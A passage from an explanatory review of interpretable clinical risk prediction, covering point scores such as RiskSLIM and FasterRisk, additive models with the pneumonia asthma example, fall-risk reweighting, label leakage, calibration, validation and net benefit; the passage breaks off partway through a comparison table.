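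Each module outputs yes or no, and a final module turns the five outputs into a prediction. To train a module, the algorithm compares patients who differ only in that module's inputs. If patients with both sepsis and renal failure die more often than otherwise identical patients with sepsis alone, the algorithm assigns a strong link between those two input combinations. It then divides the combinations into a "yes" group and a "no" group so that as much of the total link strength as possible runs between the groups.

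The layout also depended partly on the data. A random forest first ranked all the available codes by how well they predicted death, and a physician then chose from them and arranged them into modules. The team left out heart failure because, in their data, it did little to distinguish survivors from patients who died.

Samadi and colleagues trained the model at one German hospital and tested it at four others. They gave XGBoost the same 12 inputs for comparison, so any difference comes from the structure and the training method.

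| Hospital | Patients | Died | AUC, XGBoost | AUC, modules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training hospital | 1,391 | 31.6% | 0.930 | 0.921 |
| Hospital 1 | 254 | 30.7% | 0.842 | 0.863 |
| Hospital 2 | 558 | 64.2% | 0.933 | 0.933 |
| Hospital 3 | 948 | 23.1% | 0.852 | 0.881 |
| Hospital 4 | 2,171 | 24.7% | 0.864 | 0.892 |

XGBoost did slightly better where it was trained, and the modules did better at three of the other four hospitals, as we would expect if the clinical structure prevents overfitting. At Hospital 1 the difference is well within the margin of error, about ±0.05 with 78 deaths. Hospital 4 should provide the strongest evidence because it is the largest, but its published figures are inconsistent. With a death rate of 24.7%, the reported sensitivity (82.6%) and positive predictive value (88.0%) imply an accuracy of about 93% and an F1 of 0.85, but the paper gives 90.4% and 0.896.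 The figures for the other hospitals are consistent. A logistic regression on the 12 inputs would have been a useful third comparison, since it is also simple enough to resist overfitting.

The modules that Samadi and colleagues describe as black boxes are small enough to list in full. The largest of the five has four yes/no inputs, so it has 16 possible cases. The five together have 34 cases and the final module has 32, so the entire model would fit on two printed pages. A clinician could look up any patient by hand, which would be more direct than the SHAP values that Samadi and colleagues use to explain the modules' contributions.

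The mental disorder module lowers the predicted risk of death. Samadi and colleagues note that most studies find the opposite, and they suggest that different disorders have different effects. The timing of the diagnosis codes may also explain the result. The inputs include diagnoses that staff recorded during the stay, and a patient who dies early under deep sedation may never be awake enough to be diagnosed with delirium. The code would then partly reflect that a patient survived long enough to receive it. Because the model uses these later diagnoses, its AUCs also overstate how well it could predict risk on the day of admission. Samadi and colleagues call the model a proof of concept and note that it could be rebuilt with admission codes only.

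The group's next model avoids this problem by using measurements from the first 24 hours of ventilation. In *GPT-4o and the quest for machine learning interpretability*, Samadi, Nikulina and colleagues (2025) had the language model GPT-4o write a short text for each input on how it affects mortality. An algorithm grouped inputs with similar texts, and a physician checked and named the six resulting groups: liver failure, infection, renal failure, hypoxia (lack of oxygen), cardiac failure and mechanical ventilation. Each group has its own XGBoost model, and another XGBoost model combines their outputs.

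The study covered 16,018 patients at a single hospital. On the 3,260 patients from the later period, the new model's AUC for death within seven days was 0.784, compared with 0.780 for an ordinary XGBoost model with all the inputs, so the structure made almost no difference to accuracy. The new model found 42.4% of the deaths, against 27.0% for XGBoost, but the 69 additional deaths it found came with about 88 more false alarms, so the gain mostly reflects a different threshold. Both AUCs are far below those in the earlier study. The patients and the outcome differ, but the loss of codes from later in the stay is probably part of the reason.

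The new modules are too complicated to print as tables, so a doctor sees six scores and has to trust their names, which are not always accurate. GPT-4o's texts led the algorithm to put age, sex and body mass index in the mechanical ventilation group, along with ventilator settings and lung measurements. A high "mechanical ventilation" score may therefore mean that the patient's lungs are failing, or only that the patient is old.

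## Choosing a model form that clinicians can read

Grouping inputs by organ did not make the last of these models readable, because each group still went into an XGBoost model. Researchers can instead choose a formula short enough to read and fit it to the data. The main options, from simplest to most flexible, are point scores, logistic regression and sums of curves. All of them add up contributions from the inputs, but they differ in the shapes those contributions can take.

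### Point scores

A point score gives each finding a small whole number of points and converts the total into a risk. CHADS2, which estimates the risk of stroke in people with atrial fibrillation, gives two points for an earlier stroke and one each for heart failure, high blood pressure, diabetes and an age of 75 or over. A panel of experts chose the inputs and the points.

*Learning Optimized Risk Scores* (Ustun and Rudin, 2016) describes RiskSLIM, a program that learns a risk score's points from data. Ustun and Rudin worked with Massachusetts General Hospital to predict seizures in intensive care using the program. The data were 5,427 brain-wave recordings from 41 hospitals, and 12.5% of the patients had a seizure within the next 24 hours. The resulting score, 2HELPS2B, uses six of the 87 available inputs.

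| Finding | Points |
|---|---|
| Any pattern that repeats more than twice a second | 1 |
| Epileptiform discharges | 1 |
| A lateralised or bilateral periodic pattern, or lateralised rhythmic delta waves | 1 |
| Fast or sharp activity on top of a pattern | 1 |
| Earlier seizures | 1 |
| Brief rhythmic discharges | 2 |

The total converts to a risk as follows:

probability = 1 / (1 + e^(−(points − 3)))

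Suppose a patient has had a seizure before, and the recording shows a lateralised periodic pattern that repeats 2.5 times a second. The patient gets 3 points, so the risk is 50%. If the recording also contains brief rhythmic discharges, the total is 5 and the risk is 88%. A physician can do this in their head and see which finding raised the risk.

This simplicity makes the score less precise. Each point multiplies the odds by e, about 2.7, so the score cannot represent a finding that multiplies them by 1.5. It also gives different points to patterns that repeat 1.9 and 2.1 times a second, but the same points to those that repeat 2.1 and 3 times.

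### How programs find the points

The traditional method is to fit a logistic regression and round its weights. Liu, Zhong and colleagues (2022), in *FasterRisk*, give the example weights 1.45, 0.87, 0.83, 0.47, 0.23 and 0.15, which round to 1, 1, 1, 0, 0 and 0, so the first input loses almost a third of its weight and three inputs disappear. Multiplying all the weights by a constant before rounding preserves more detail, but it also pushes the predicted probabilities towards 0 and 1 unless the conversion to a risk changes too. On data from 961 women with breast lesions, Ustun and Rudin found almost the same AUC for plain rounding (0.832), rescaled rounding (0.846) and RiskSLIM (0.843). However, the average gap between predicted and observed risk, which AUC doesn't measure, was 10.5%, 16.2% and 5.0% respectively.

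RiskSLIM skips the rounding and searches directly among whole numbers, usually from −5 to 5, for the score that minimises

average prediction error + C × number of inputs used

The error for a patient is the negative logarithm of the probability the score assigned to the actual outcome. A patient who had a seizure has an error of 0.69 if the predicted risk was 50%, and 0.13 if it was 88%. C sets how much accuracy an extra input must add to be included.

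There are about 500 trillion ways to choose six of 87 inputs and give each a weight in that range, too many to try one by one. RiskSLIM divides the possibilities into regions and calculates a lower limit on the error of the scores in each. It discards any region whose limit is higher than the error of the best score found so far. To reduce computation, it replaces the curved error function with flat planes that touch it from below, adding more planes as the search goes on. When no regions remain, it has proved that its score is the best one for the training data. With a 20-minute limit, it completed this proof on two of six test datasets.

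The proof is useful when clinicians want a simpler score. The seizure team later asked for at most four inputs and set other requirements, such as no more than two cut-offs for the frequency of any pattern. RiskSLIM found the best score that met all of them, with an AUC of 0.801, compared with 0.819 for 2HELPS2B. Because the search ran to the end, the team could attribute the drop in AUC to its own requirements. Under the same requirements, the best score from a rounding method had an AUC of 0.754. *Learning an Interpretable Risk Scoring System for Maximizing Decision Net Benefit* (2026) builds on RiskSLIM but chooses points to maximize the net benefit of decisions.

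FasterRisk gives up the proof in exchange for speed. It first adds inputs one at a time, keeping the ten best partial models at each step, to find an accurate model with unrounded weights. It then swaps single inputs to collect other models that are nearly as good. Finally, it tries about 20 multipliers for each model, rounds the weights one by one so as to keep the error low, and divides the total by the multiplier m when calculating the risk:

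probability = 1 / (1 + e^(−(points + intercept) / m))

The multiplier m lets each point multiply the odds by less than 2.7. In Liu and colleagues' score for breast lesions, m is about 3.3 and each point multiplies the odds of cancer by 1.36. The score gives 4 points for an irregular shape, 2 for a spiculated (spiky) margin, 3 for an age of 60 or over, −2 for an oval shape and −5 for a well-defined margin. A woman of 65 with an irregular, spiculated lesion has 9 points. Her risk is 90% by the formula but 71.4% by the printed conversion table, which has a single entry for 5 points or more, so even a score this short needs checking against its table.

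Clinicians can choose among models that perform almost equally well. A second breast score, which omits oval shape and adds a point for age 45 or over, had a test AUC of 0.859, compared with 0.853 for the first.

Zhu, Tian and colleagues (2023), in *Fast and Interpretable Mortality Risk Scores for Critical Care Patients*, extended FasterRisk so that users can limit the number of inputs and require risk to rise with some of them. They trained scores to predict death in hospital on 30,238 intensive care patients from one database and tested them on another database from different hospitals.

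| Score | Inputs | AUC in the other hospitals |
|---|---|---|
| OASIS (existing) | 10 | 0.805 |
| New score | 10 | 0.844 |
| SAPS II (existing) | 17 | 0.844 |
| New score | 15 | 0.859 |
| New score | 40 | 0.864 |
| APACHE IVa (existing) | 142 | 0.873 |

Going from 10 to 15 inputs raised the AUC by 0.015, and the next 25 inputs added only 0.005. Zhu and colleagues could not calculate APACHE on their training data because the database lacked the admission diagnoses that APACHE needs.

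### From straight lines to curves

Logistic regression allows weights of any size:

log-odds = b₀ + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + …

Each input's contribution is a straight line, so every extra degree of body temperature changes the log-odds by the same amount. That cannot be right for inputs like temperature, which are dangerous both when high and when low. Analysts often get around this by cutting an input into ranges, which already gives a rough curve. The 15-input intensive care score, for example, gives 0 points for blood urea nitrogen (a waste product that the kidneys remove) up to 15, 2 points up to 23, 5 points up to 64 and 7 points above that.

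A generalized additive model (GAM) learns a curve f for each input:

log-odds = b₀ + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + …

The curves can bend, level off or jump, and a reader can look at them one by one. But the contribution of age must be the same whether or not the patient has cancer. Adding terms for pairs of inputs removes this restriction:

log-odds = b₀ + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + … + f₁₂(x₁, x₂) + …

Each pair term can be shown as a heat map. The algorithm usually fits the single curves first, then ranks the possible pairs by how much of the remaining error they explain and keeps the best few. The explainable boosting machine (EBM), a widely used version, builds the curves and heat maps from many small decision trees. It cannot represent an effect that depends on three inputs at once.

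Neural additive models go back to using one curve per input, but a separate small neural network produces each curve. Because each network has only one input, a plot of its output against that input shows everything it does, and nobody needs to read its weights. These models can represent the same relationships as other GAMs. Their main advantage is that developers can train them together with a larger network, such as one that scores images.

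### The pneumonia model

The best-known argument for curves comes from a mid-1990s project described in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015). The project aimed to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit high-risk patients and treat the others as outpatients. Neural networks were the most accurate method, with an AUC of 0.86 on one dataset, compared with 0.77 for logistic regression.

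Another method in the project produced readable rules, one of which linked asthma to a lower risk of death among pneumonia patients. The pattern was real, because hospitals usually sent pneumonia patients with asthma straight to intensive care, where treatment worked so well that fewer of them died than in the general population. The North Carolina Medical Journal's introduction to a 2024 interview with Caruana also cited earlier research that people with asthma tend to seek care sooner. A model that used this pattern to decide on admission would have sent home patients whose lower risk depended on hospital treatment.

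The team assumed that the neural networks had learned that asthma lowers risk. It knew several ways to fix this, such as retraining the networks without asthmatic patients, but it rejected them because nobody could tell what else they had learned. For example, if pregnant women had also received aggressive treatment, the networks might have recommended sending them home too. The team chose logistic regression instead. That model had learned the same thing about asthma, but anyone could find the weight and change it.

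Two decades later, Caruana and colleagues returned to one of the project's datasets, which had 14,199 patients, 46 inputs and a death rate of 10.9%. They trained the models on 9,847 patients and tested them on the other 4,352. They also predicted which patients would return to hospital within 30 days of discharge, using 3,956 inputs, with 195,901 patients for training and 100,823 for testing.

| Model | AUC, pneumonia deaths | AUC, readmission |
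|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.8432 | 0.7523 |
| GAM | 0.8542 | 0.7795 |
| GAM with pairs | 0.8576 | 0.7833 |
| Random forest | 0.8460 | 0.7671 |
| Boosted trees | 0.8493 | 0.7835 |

The pneumonia test set contained about 470 deaths, which gives each AUC a margin of roughly ±0.02, so the order of the five models is uncertain. On the far larger readmission test set, the GAM with pairs clearly beat logistic regression and tied with boosted trees. There is no sign in either dataset that readable curves reduced accuracy, but straight lines did reduce it somewhat on readmission.

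### One patient, term by term

Every curve in the pneumonia model averages zero across the training patients, so a contribution above zero means a higher risk than average. Caruana and colleagues put the starting value at about −2.2, or a risk of 10%. The contributions below are approximate, taken from their description of the curves, and are for an invented patient whose other inputs contribute nothing.

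| Term | Patient | Contribution to log-odds |
|---|---|---|
| Starting value | | −2.20 |
| Age | 86 | +0.35 |
| Temperature | 41.6°C | +1.00 |
| Diastolic blood pressure | 40 | +1.00 |
| Total | | +0.15 |

A total of 0.15 gives a risk of 54%. With a normal temperature and blood pressure, the same patient would have a total of −1.85 and a risk of 14%. A 40-year-old with the same fever and low blood pressure would get −0.27 for age and have a risk of 38%. As in the seizure score, a contribution of 1 multiplies the odds by about 2.7, but here the contributions can be any size and change gradually.

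The model also has ten pair terms, which the algorithm selected from 1,035 possible pairs. In the term for age and cancer, the extra risk is highest for the youngest patients with cancer and declines for those who develop it later. For patients without cancer, risk rises with age. Caruana and colleagues suggest that differences between childhood and adult cancers explain this. A single age curve could not represent both patterns.

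### Editing a model by hand

The asthma curve still showed a lower risk in 2015, but this time the researchers could see it and correct it, either by setting the curve to zero or by redrawing it so that asthma raised the risk. They also found that chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain appeared to protect patients, probably for similar reasons. Researchers on the 1990s project had not noticed either effect.

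The data cannot be used to determine the corrected value, because the asthma weight reflects the unusually good care these patients received and not the effect of asthma itself. Setting the curve to zero treats asthmatics as average patients, although their risk without intensive care is probably higher. Any upward correction is a clinical judgement, and it will usually lower the AUC on the hospital's own records, where asthmatics died less often. Deleting asthma from the data and retraining is riskier than editing the curve. Caruana and colleagues warn that removing an input changes the remaining curves, so the curve for chronic lung disease, for example, could absorb part of the same pattern.

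Wang, Kale and colleagues (2021) built a tool for this kind of editing, described in *GAM Changer*. In their example, doctors replace part of the pneumonia curve with a gradual rise between the ages of 81 and 87. The tool recalculates the model's performance as they work, describes the patients each change affects, and keeps a history so that others can see and reverse each edit. *Interpretability, Then What?* (2022) describes the tool more fully and adds a user study.

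Deciding whether to smooth a curve can be hard. Caruana and colleagues noticed a jump in risk at about age 86 and could not tell whether the model had overfitted or whether doctors treated patients over 85 differently. If treatment caused the jump, smoothing would erase a real pattern. The people who build the model do most of this work. In the 2024 interview, Caruana said that developers clean up a model before deployment and that many end users never want to look at it.

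### Relearning the weights of a fall-risk tool

A hospital can also keep a score its staff already know and fit only the points to patient records. Nurses in the Johns Hopkins hospitals regularly complete the Johns Hopkins Fall Risk Assessment Tool, which has 18 yes/no items. Totals below 6 mean low risk and totals above 13 mean high risk. The tool's designers set the points from published evidence, without fitting them to patient records. Ganjkhanloo, Springer and colleagues (2025), in *An interpretable data-driven approach to optimizing clinical fall risk assessment*, fitted the points to records from three hospitals.

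The researchers labelled patients mainly by the precautions that nurses took, rather than by falls, because only 498 of 54,207 stays (0.9%) included a fall and precautions had probably prevented others. They labelled a patient high-risk if nurses used at least six intensive measures, such as a bed alarm or constant observation, in each three-day window for at least half of the stay. Patients with no more than one such measure were labelled low-risk. This gave 13,945 high-risk and 20,265 low-risk stays.

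The new score is still a weighted sum of the items. The fitting procedure looks for weights that make the labels as probable as possible under two models together, one that treats the score minus 6 as the log-odds of high risk and one that treats the score minus 13 that way. This keeps the old cut-offs usable. No weight may be negative, and a more severe level of age, medication or equipment must count for at least as much as a milder one.

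| Model | AUC with the 18 items | AUC with 22 more inputs from the record |
|---|---|---|
| Original tool | 0.86 | |
| Reweighted tool | 0.90 | 0.91 |
| XGBoost | 0.93 | 0.94 |

Reweighting the tool while keeping its form closed more than half of its original AUC gap with XGBoost, leaving it 0.03 behind. The study did not include an EBM, which might have closed more of the gap with a few pairwise interaction terms.

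The new weights are easy to inspect. The weight for needing help to move rose from 2 points to 6.5, and the weight for altered awareness rose from 1 to 4, but the weight for a fall in the previous six months surprisingly dropped from 5 to 0. Zero is the lower limit, so this weight would probably have been negative without the constraint. This may be because the label records which patients nurses protected. Nurses may also have chosen some precautions because of the original score, which would make that score look better than it is.

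In Ganjkhanloo and colleagues' patient counts, the original tool classified 183 of the 498 patients who fell as high-risk, and the version with the 18 items reweighted classified 244. But the number of high-risk patients who did not fall also rose, from 7,115 to 12,429. That is about 87 more non-fallers flagged for each additional faller, although precautions may have kept some of them from falling. Lowering the original tool's cut-off might have achieved something similar. The paper's text reports a sensitivity of 34% for the version with extra inputs at the high-risk cut-off, but the counts for the same labels imply 56%.

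Weights such as 6.5 and 2.4 are no longer practical for mental arithmetic, so the same group's *Joint Score-Threshold Optimization for Interpretable Risk Assessment* (2025) presents a whole-number version. For this version, patients who fell were labelled high risk, and patients with neither a fall nor any intensive precaution were labelled low risk. On test data, the AUC rose from 0.88 to 0.94, and the score classed 42 of the 88 patients who fell as high risk, compared with 26 for the original tool. The labels left out 82% of patients, including most of the difficult cases, so the AUCs are probably too high for an ordinary ward. Altered awareness went from 1 point to 13, and the high-risk group starts above 13, so that item plus almost any other puts a patient in it.

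### Where readability runs out

A readable formula can still be too long. The study of the whole-number fall score reports that bedside tools typically have 5 to 10 items. According to *Automatic Construction of Clinical Scoring Systems with LLM Agents* (2026), unequal points are acceptable when software does the sum, because nobody has to calculate under pressure. For additive models, Caruana and colleagues suggest showing all the terms in a familiar order if there are fewer than about 50, and sorting them by importance if there are more.

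The readmission model in "Intelligible Models for HealthCare" has 4,456 terms, so the paper shows only the six largest for each patient. For one patient with a predicted risk of 93%, those six raised the log-odds by 1.49, but going from the average risk of 8.9% to 93% takes an increase of about 4.95. Although the formula is fully open, the six curves a doctor sees therefore account for only 30% of the increase. Four of the six also describe nearly the same thing, the number of hospital stays ever and in the past 12, six and three months.

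Missing values cause a different problem. In the pneumonia data, 91% of patients had a heart rate of 0, which meant that staff had not measured it or had assumed it was normal. The risk curve for heart rate was high at both ends and flat from 40 to 120, and Caruana and colleagues found that the data contained no heart rates in that range. If a hospital entered real measurements in that range, its predictions would come from a part of the curve with no data behind it. In the urea curve, an unmeasured level lowered the predicted risk, probably because doctors do not order the test for patients who look healthy. The model would lose that information at a hospital that tested everyone.

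Curves at least make such problems visible. Chen and Tan (2023), in *Missing Values and Imputation in Healthcare Data*, use EBMs to investigate why values are missing and to detect the risks of filling them in. *Handling missing values in clinical machine learning* (2024) surveyed clinicians, who preferred to rely on what staff had observed, and recommends models that can handle missing values directly. Zhu and colleagues gave their algorithm separate yes/no inputs for whether a value was known.

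No model form can help if the inputs themselves have no meaning. The raw CLIP model in the Facebook study was a logistic regression, but a weight of 0.6 on one of its hundreds of unnamed numbers would tell a clinician nothing. The weights are also partly arbitrary. Suppose a model uses two such numbers:

log-odds = 0.6 × z₁ − 0.2 × z₂

Define a as z₁ + z₂ and b as z₁ − z₂. The same model is then

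log-odds = 0.2 × a + 0.4 × b

Both versions make identical predictions, but the first has a negative weight and the second has none. Nobody would make this substitution with age and blood pressure, because each means something and their sum does not. When the inputs are unnamed numbers, there is no reason to prefer either version, so the sign of a weight cannot support any clinical conclusion.

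## Testing the model before comparing it with anything

Reading a model's formula can reveal a wrong sign or an implausible input, but only testing can show how well the model will work on new patients. Researchers first fix the moment of prediction, then separate training patients from test patients, make sure there are enough outcomes, check the predicted probabilities, and finally try the model at another hospital. A mistake at an early step makes the results of every later step unreliable.

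### Fixing the moment of prediction

A risk model makes its prediction at a particular moment, such as the end of triage or the first hour after admission. If it uses an input that staff record later, or one that already reflects the outcome, it has target leakage. It does well on old records and fails in use, because that information does not exist yet when a doctor needs the prediction. HACHI's question about a brain bleed was one example, and hospital diagnosis codes are a more common one.

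Ramadan, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Diagnostic Codes in AI Prediction Models and Label Leakage*, measured how much diagnosis codes can leak the outcome. They trained three models on 422,534 admissions to a Boston hospital from MIMIC-IV, a public database, to predict death in hospital from the diagnosis codes of the same stay. Without vital signs, laboratory results or medication data, the models reached AUCs of 0.971 to 0.976, higher than those of published models that also used the rest of the record. In the logistic regression, a code for cardiac arrest multiplied the odds of death by 220, brain death by 113 and palliative care by 98. Coders finalise these codes after discharge, so no doctor could have used them during the stay.

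A clinician would spot brain death in a list of inputs, but some leaks look harmless. A superficial injury to the cornea was the 17th most important input in the XGBoost model. Ramadan and colleagues suggest that clinicians document minor problems when a patient is stable, which would make the code a sign of survival. They also reviewed 100 studies that used MIMIC data. Of the 92 that predicted an outcome of the current stay, 37 used that stay's diagnosis codes, despite a warning in the database's documentation.

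Ramadan and colleagues recommend fixing the moment of prediction before building the model, then determining when staff could first have seen each input. Labels in the record can mislead about timing. For example, coders add the "present on admission" flag after they assign the diagnosis code, so the flag doesn't prove that the diagnosis was known early. The researchers recommend relying on the time at which the record system stored an entry, and publishing a short statement on the source and timing of each kind of input.

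Information recorded before a diagnosis can still reveal the outcome to a model. *A framework for understanding label leakage in machine learning for health care* (2023) argues that developers need more than a "no time machine" rule, which bars inputs from after the time of prediction. *Why do probabilistic clinical models fail to transport between sites* gives the example of a sepsis model that uses antibiotic treatment as an input. A doctor may order antibiotics before the diagnosis, but the order shows that the doctor already suspects sepsis. The same paper describes a leak caused by the time period researchers choose for each patient. If records run from admission to onset for patients with sepsis, but from admission to discharge for other patients, the time since admission gives away much of the answer.

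Theory-based inputs are especially prone to label leakage, because a field's theory often shapes its definition of the outcome too. *Label leakage unmasked* examined autism screening data in which a scoring rule had turned questionnaire answers into the outcome label, so a model given those answers as inputs only had to learn the rule. With only demographic inputs, three very different families of models had AUCs within 0.04 of one another, so the choice of model hardly mattered. *From chronic kidney disease classification to genuine early prediction* found a similar problem in many studies that "predict" kidney disease from the laboratory values doctors use to define it.

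### Keeping the test patients out of the training

The second step is to split the data into training and test sets. If one person's records are in both, the model can learn to recognise the person instead of the illness. The smartphone models looked accurate on people in their training data and failed on new ones. A random split also mixes old and new records, which hides the effect of changes in clinical practice. Ramadan and colleagues dealt with both problems by sorting admissions by date and using the first 70% for training, the next 10% for tuning and the last 20% for testing. They then removed anyone from the tuning and test sets who also had an admission in the training set.

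The split protects the test only if nobody uses the test patients' outcomes to make decisions about the model. Zhang and colleagues advise researchers to split the data before they fill in missing values, and to select inputs and balance the outcome groups inside the training data. For example, suppose a researcher screens 1,000 inputs that are unrelated to the outcome on 50 patients with the outcome and 50 without. The AUCs of these inputs will vary around 0.5 with a standard deviation of about 0.06, so the best of them will have an AUC of about 0.69 by luck. On new patients, its AUC will be about 0.5.

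In a hybrid model, people make many of the choices, from the constructs to the wording of each question. *PROBAST+AI* (Moons, Damen and colleagues, 2025), a tool for judging studies of risk models, includes a question on whether researchers who resample their data repeat every step of model development each time. Unlike a program, an expert who reviews the model cannot start afresh in each round after seeing earlier results, so resampling cannot replace an untouched test set for such a model.

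The test patients should also resemble the patients on whom the hospital will use the model. Shukla and Barboi (2026), in *A Domain-Structured Ensemble Framework for Perioperative Outcome Prediction*, predicted delirium after surgery from 5,386 operations in Indiana. They split the data by patient and also ran a test by date, training on operations up to 2017 and testing on later ones. Half of the patients had delirium, however, because the researchers had paired each case with a patient of similar age and the same sex and race who did not have it. They corrected the probabilities for a realistic rate of delirium by shifting the log-odds:

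corrected log-odds = log-odds + log-odds of the real rate − log-odds of the sample's rate

If the real rate is 10%, the shift turns a prediction of 50% into 10%. But it can't restore the information that the pairing removed. The median age was 65 in both groups, so the model couldn't learn that older patients are at greater risk, and it will probably underestimate the risk of the very old.

### Enough outcomes to learn from

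A model with many inputs and few outcomes fits chance patterns in its sample. *Tabular foundation models are not a shortcut to calibrated clinical risk prediction* (Ebrahim, 2026) studied this with simulated patients, whose true risks are known, unlike those of real patients. It compared a logistic regression adapted to rare outcomes with three large networks that other developers had pretrained on simulated tables. A model counted as adequate if its average predicted risk was very close to the true average and its predictions were neither too extreme nor too cautious. Even with 3,000 training patients, the regression and the two better networks met this standard in only 63% to 83% of samples when 10% or 30% of patients had the outcome. When 3% had it, or about 90 patients, they met it in 35% to 50% of samples.

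Researchers can estimate the number of patients they need beforehand. Shukla and Barboi used a published formula for this:

n = exp[(−0.508 + 0.259 × ln(φ) + 0.504 × ln(p) − ln(m)) / 0.544]

Here φ is the share of patients with the outcome, p is the number of candidate inputs, and m is the average error in the predicted probabilities that the researchers will accept. With φ = 0.5, p = 74 and m = 0.05, Shukla and Barboi needed 3,756 operations and had 5,386. Formulas of this kind come from work on regression, and the boosted trees they used may need more data.

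For the Facebook study, with 24 inputs and 10.9% of people at high risk, the same formula gives about 640 people for an average error of five percentage points. The training sets had 634, just short of that, and five points is a large error when the average risk is 11%. An average error of two points would require about 3,500 people.

The number p counts every input that the researchers considered, including those they dropped after looking at the outcomes. Theory can therefore reduce the number of patients needed by ruling out inputs before anyone sees the data. A hybrid loses that advantage if a language model proposes hundreds of questions and tries them all on the same patients.

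The test set also needs enough patients who have the outcome. *Prediction models for mortality in patients with acute on chronic liver failure* treats fewer than 100 as a fault. Even with 100 patients who have the outcome and 900 who don't, an AUC of 0.75 has a margin of error of about ±0.06, which is larger than most differences between models in this field.

### Checking the probabilities

The ratio of observed to predicted cases is only the first check of calibration. The next two fit small regressions to the test patients. For the calibration intercept, the regression may only shift all the predictions up or down:

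log-odds of the outcome = intercept + predicted log-odds

For the calibration slope, it may also stretch or compress them:

log-odds of the outcome = constant + slope × predicted log-odds

A perfectly calibrated model has an intercept of 0 and a slope of 1. Van Calster and colleagues report an intercept of 0.81 and a slope of 0.93 for ADNEX, the ovarian tumour model, so its predictions had about the right spread but were too low. If the shift applied equally to everyone, a predicted risk of 5% would correspond to an actual risk of 10.6%. Some women with predictions below the 10% threshold for major surgery would then have an actual risk above it, although the model ranked patients very well.

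A slope below 1 means that the predictions are too extreme. Training on too few patients usually causes this. In Ebrahim's simulation, logistic regressions trained on 200 patients with a 10% outcome rate had median slopes of about 0.72 to 0.75. If the slope is 0.75 and a prediction of 10% is correct, a prediction of 40% means a true risk of about 30%, and a prediction of 2% means a true risk of about 3%.

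Many papers instead report a Hosmer–Lemeshow test, which compares predicted and observed cases in ten risk groups, and treat a non-significant result as proof of good calibration. Van Calster and colleagues call the test outdated because it misses serious errors in small samples and finds trivial errors significant in very large ones. In Ebrahim's simulation, the test detected a known average error of one percentage point only 35% of the time. A plot of observed against predicted risk, with confidence intervals, is more informative. It can show that a model's predictions are too high for some patients and too low for others, which a single summary number may not reveal.

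Poor calibration is often easy to correct. Logistic recalibration estimates the constant and slope from patients at the new hospital and uses them to adjust later predictions. Ebrahim found that 500 local patients were usually enough to correct for a change in the outcome rate between populations, but that using only 100 could make predictions worse. In one scenario, recalibration on 100 patients raised a network's average error from 1.5 to 3.5 percentage points.

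Recalibration can also make a model look worse on the wrong measure. When Van Calster and colleagues recalibrated ADNEX, its probabilities improved, but its accuracy and F1 at the 10% threshold fell. Neither measure accounts for a missed cancer being worse than an unnecessary operation.

### Testing at another site

A model that passes all these checks at one hospital may still depend on that hospital's equipment, patients or record-keeping habits. In *Uncertainty-Calibrated Explainable Artificial Intelligence for Fetal Ultrasound Plane Classification* (2026), a review of image classifiers, 27 of 78 studies tested their model on data from a centre that had supplied no training data, and accuracy dropped by a median of 0.064. Testing elsewhere matters even more for hybrids that score concepts from clinical notes, because the same question can get a different answer where nurses write longer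 notes.

Collins, Dhiman and colleagues, in *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 1)*, distinguish internal, internal-external and external validation. Internal validation uses patients from the same population as the training data. Internal-external validation suits studies with several hospitals. Researchers train the model on all but one hospital, test it on the one left out, and repeat this until each hospital has been left out once. External validation tests the finished model on patients from another place or time. One successful validation is not conclusive, and Collins, Moons and colleagues (2024) write in *TRIPOD+AI statement* that "there is no such thing as a validated prediction model".

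A model needs testing on data from another place or time, because published averages don't show how much any one model's AUC drops in a new setting. *Clinical predictions using artificial intelligence in neurosurgery and its subspecialties* (Ghimire, Chari and colleagues, 2026) pooled the AUCs of 451 studies and got 0.86. The average was also 0.86 among the 241 studies that included such a test, but the studies covered different models and tasks, so comparing the averages does not measure that drop. Selective publication probably also raises these averages, since only 35 of the 451 studies reported an AUC below 0.70. By the review's estimate, the AUC in a new setting could be anywhere from 0.68 to 0.94.

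### Net benefit

Good ranking and good calibration do not show that a model improves decisions. Net benefit does this by putting true and false positives on one scale, using the threshold t at which a doctor would act:

net benefit = TP/n − FP/n × t/(1 − t)

TP is the number of true positives, FP the number of false positives and n the number of patients. At a threshold t of 10%, t/(1 − t) is 1/9, so nine false positives offset one true positive.

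Suppose two models assess the same 1,000 patients, of whom 100 have the disease. At the 10% threshold, Model A correctly flags 80 patients and wrongly flags 200, while Model B correctly flags 75 and wrongly flags 150.

| Strategy | True positives | False positives | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 80 | 200 | 0.080 − 0.200 × 1/9 = 0.0578 |
| Model B | 75 | 150 | 0.075 − 0.150 × 1/9 = 0.0583 |
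| Treat everyone | 100 | 900 | 0.100 − 0.900 × 1/9 = 0 |
| Treat nobody | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Model B misses five more patients than Model A but raises 50 fewer false alarms, which at this threshold is worth as much as finding about 5.6 patients. Its lead is so small that doctors would have to assess about 1,800 patients with Model B instead of Model A to gain the equivalent of one extra case found, and one more true positive for Model A would put it ahead. Both models are much better than treating everyone or nobody. A model that doesn't beat those two strategies is not worth using, whatever its AUC.

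The highest possible net benefit equals the share of patients who have the disease, so values from different populations are not comparable. At the 10% threshold, ADNEX correctly marked 414 of 894 women for major surgery and wrongly marked 164, for a net benefit of 0.443. Nearly half of these women had cancer, so 0.443 should not be read as better than 0.058. Giving all of them major surgery would have had a net benefit of 0.428. The model adds only the difference, which is equivalent to about 14 more cancers correctly treated per 1,000 women with no additional unnecessary surgery.

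A decision curve plots net benefit over the range of thresholds that reasonable doctors might choose, which for ADNEX was 5% to 40%. The better model can change with the threshold. In the example of 10,000 children with head injuries, HACHI raised about 2,500 fewer false alarms than PECARN and missed about four more injured children. If both are treated as fixed rules, PECARN has the higher net benefit only for a hospital that would scan about 690 or more uninjured children to find one more injury, a threshold below about 0.15%. Some doctors may well want a threshold that low for an injury that can kill. The calculation is as uncertain as those counts, but it shows that the choice between the two rules depends on how many uninjured children a hospital would scan to find one more injury.

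### What to compare the hybrid with

A hybrid model may beat one competitor because of its theory, its learned inputs or its small number of weights, or because the competitor was badly built. Distinguishing these explanations takes five comparisons on the same patients.

| Compare the hybrid with | To find out |
|---|---|
| The existing clinical score | whether it improves on current practice |
| The theory inputs alone | what the learned inputs add |
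| The learned inputs alone, in the same model form | what the theory adds |
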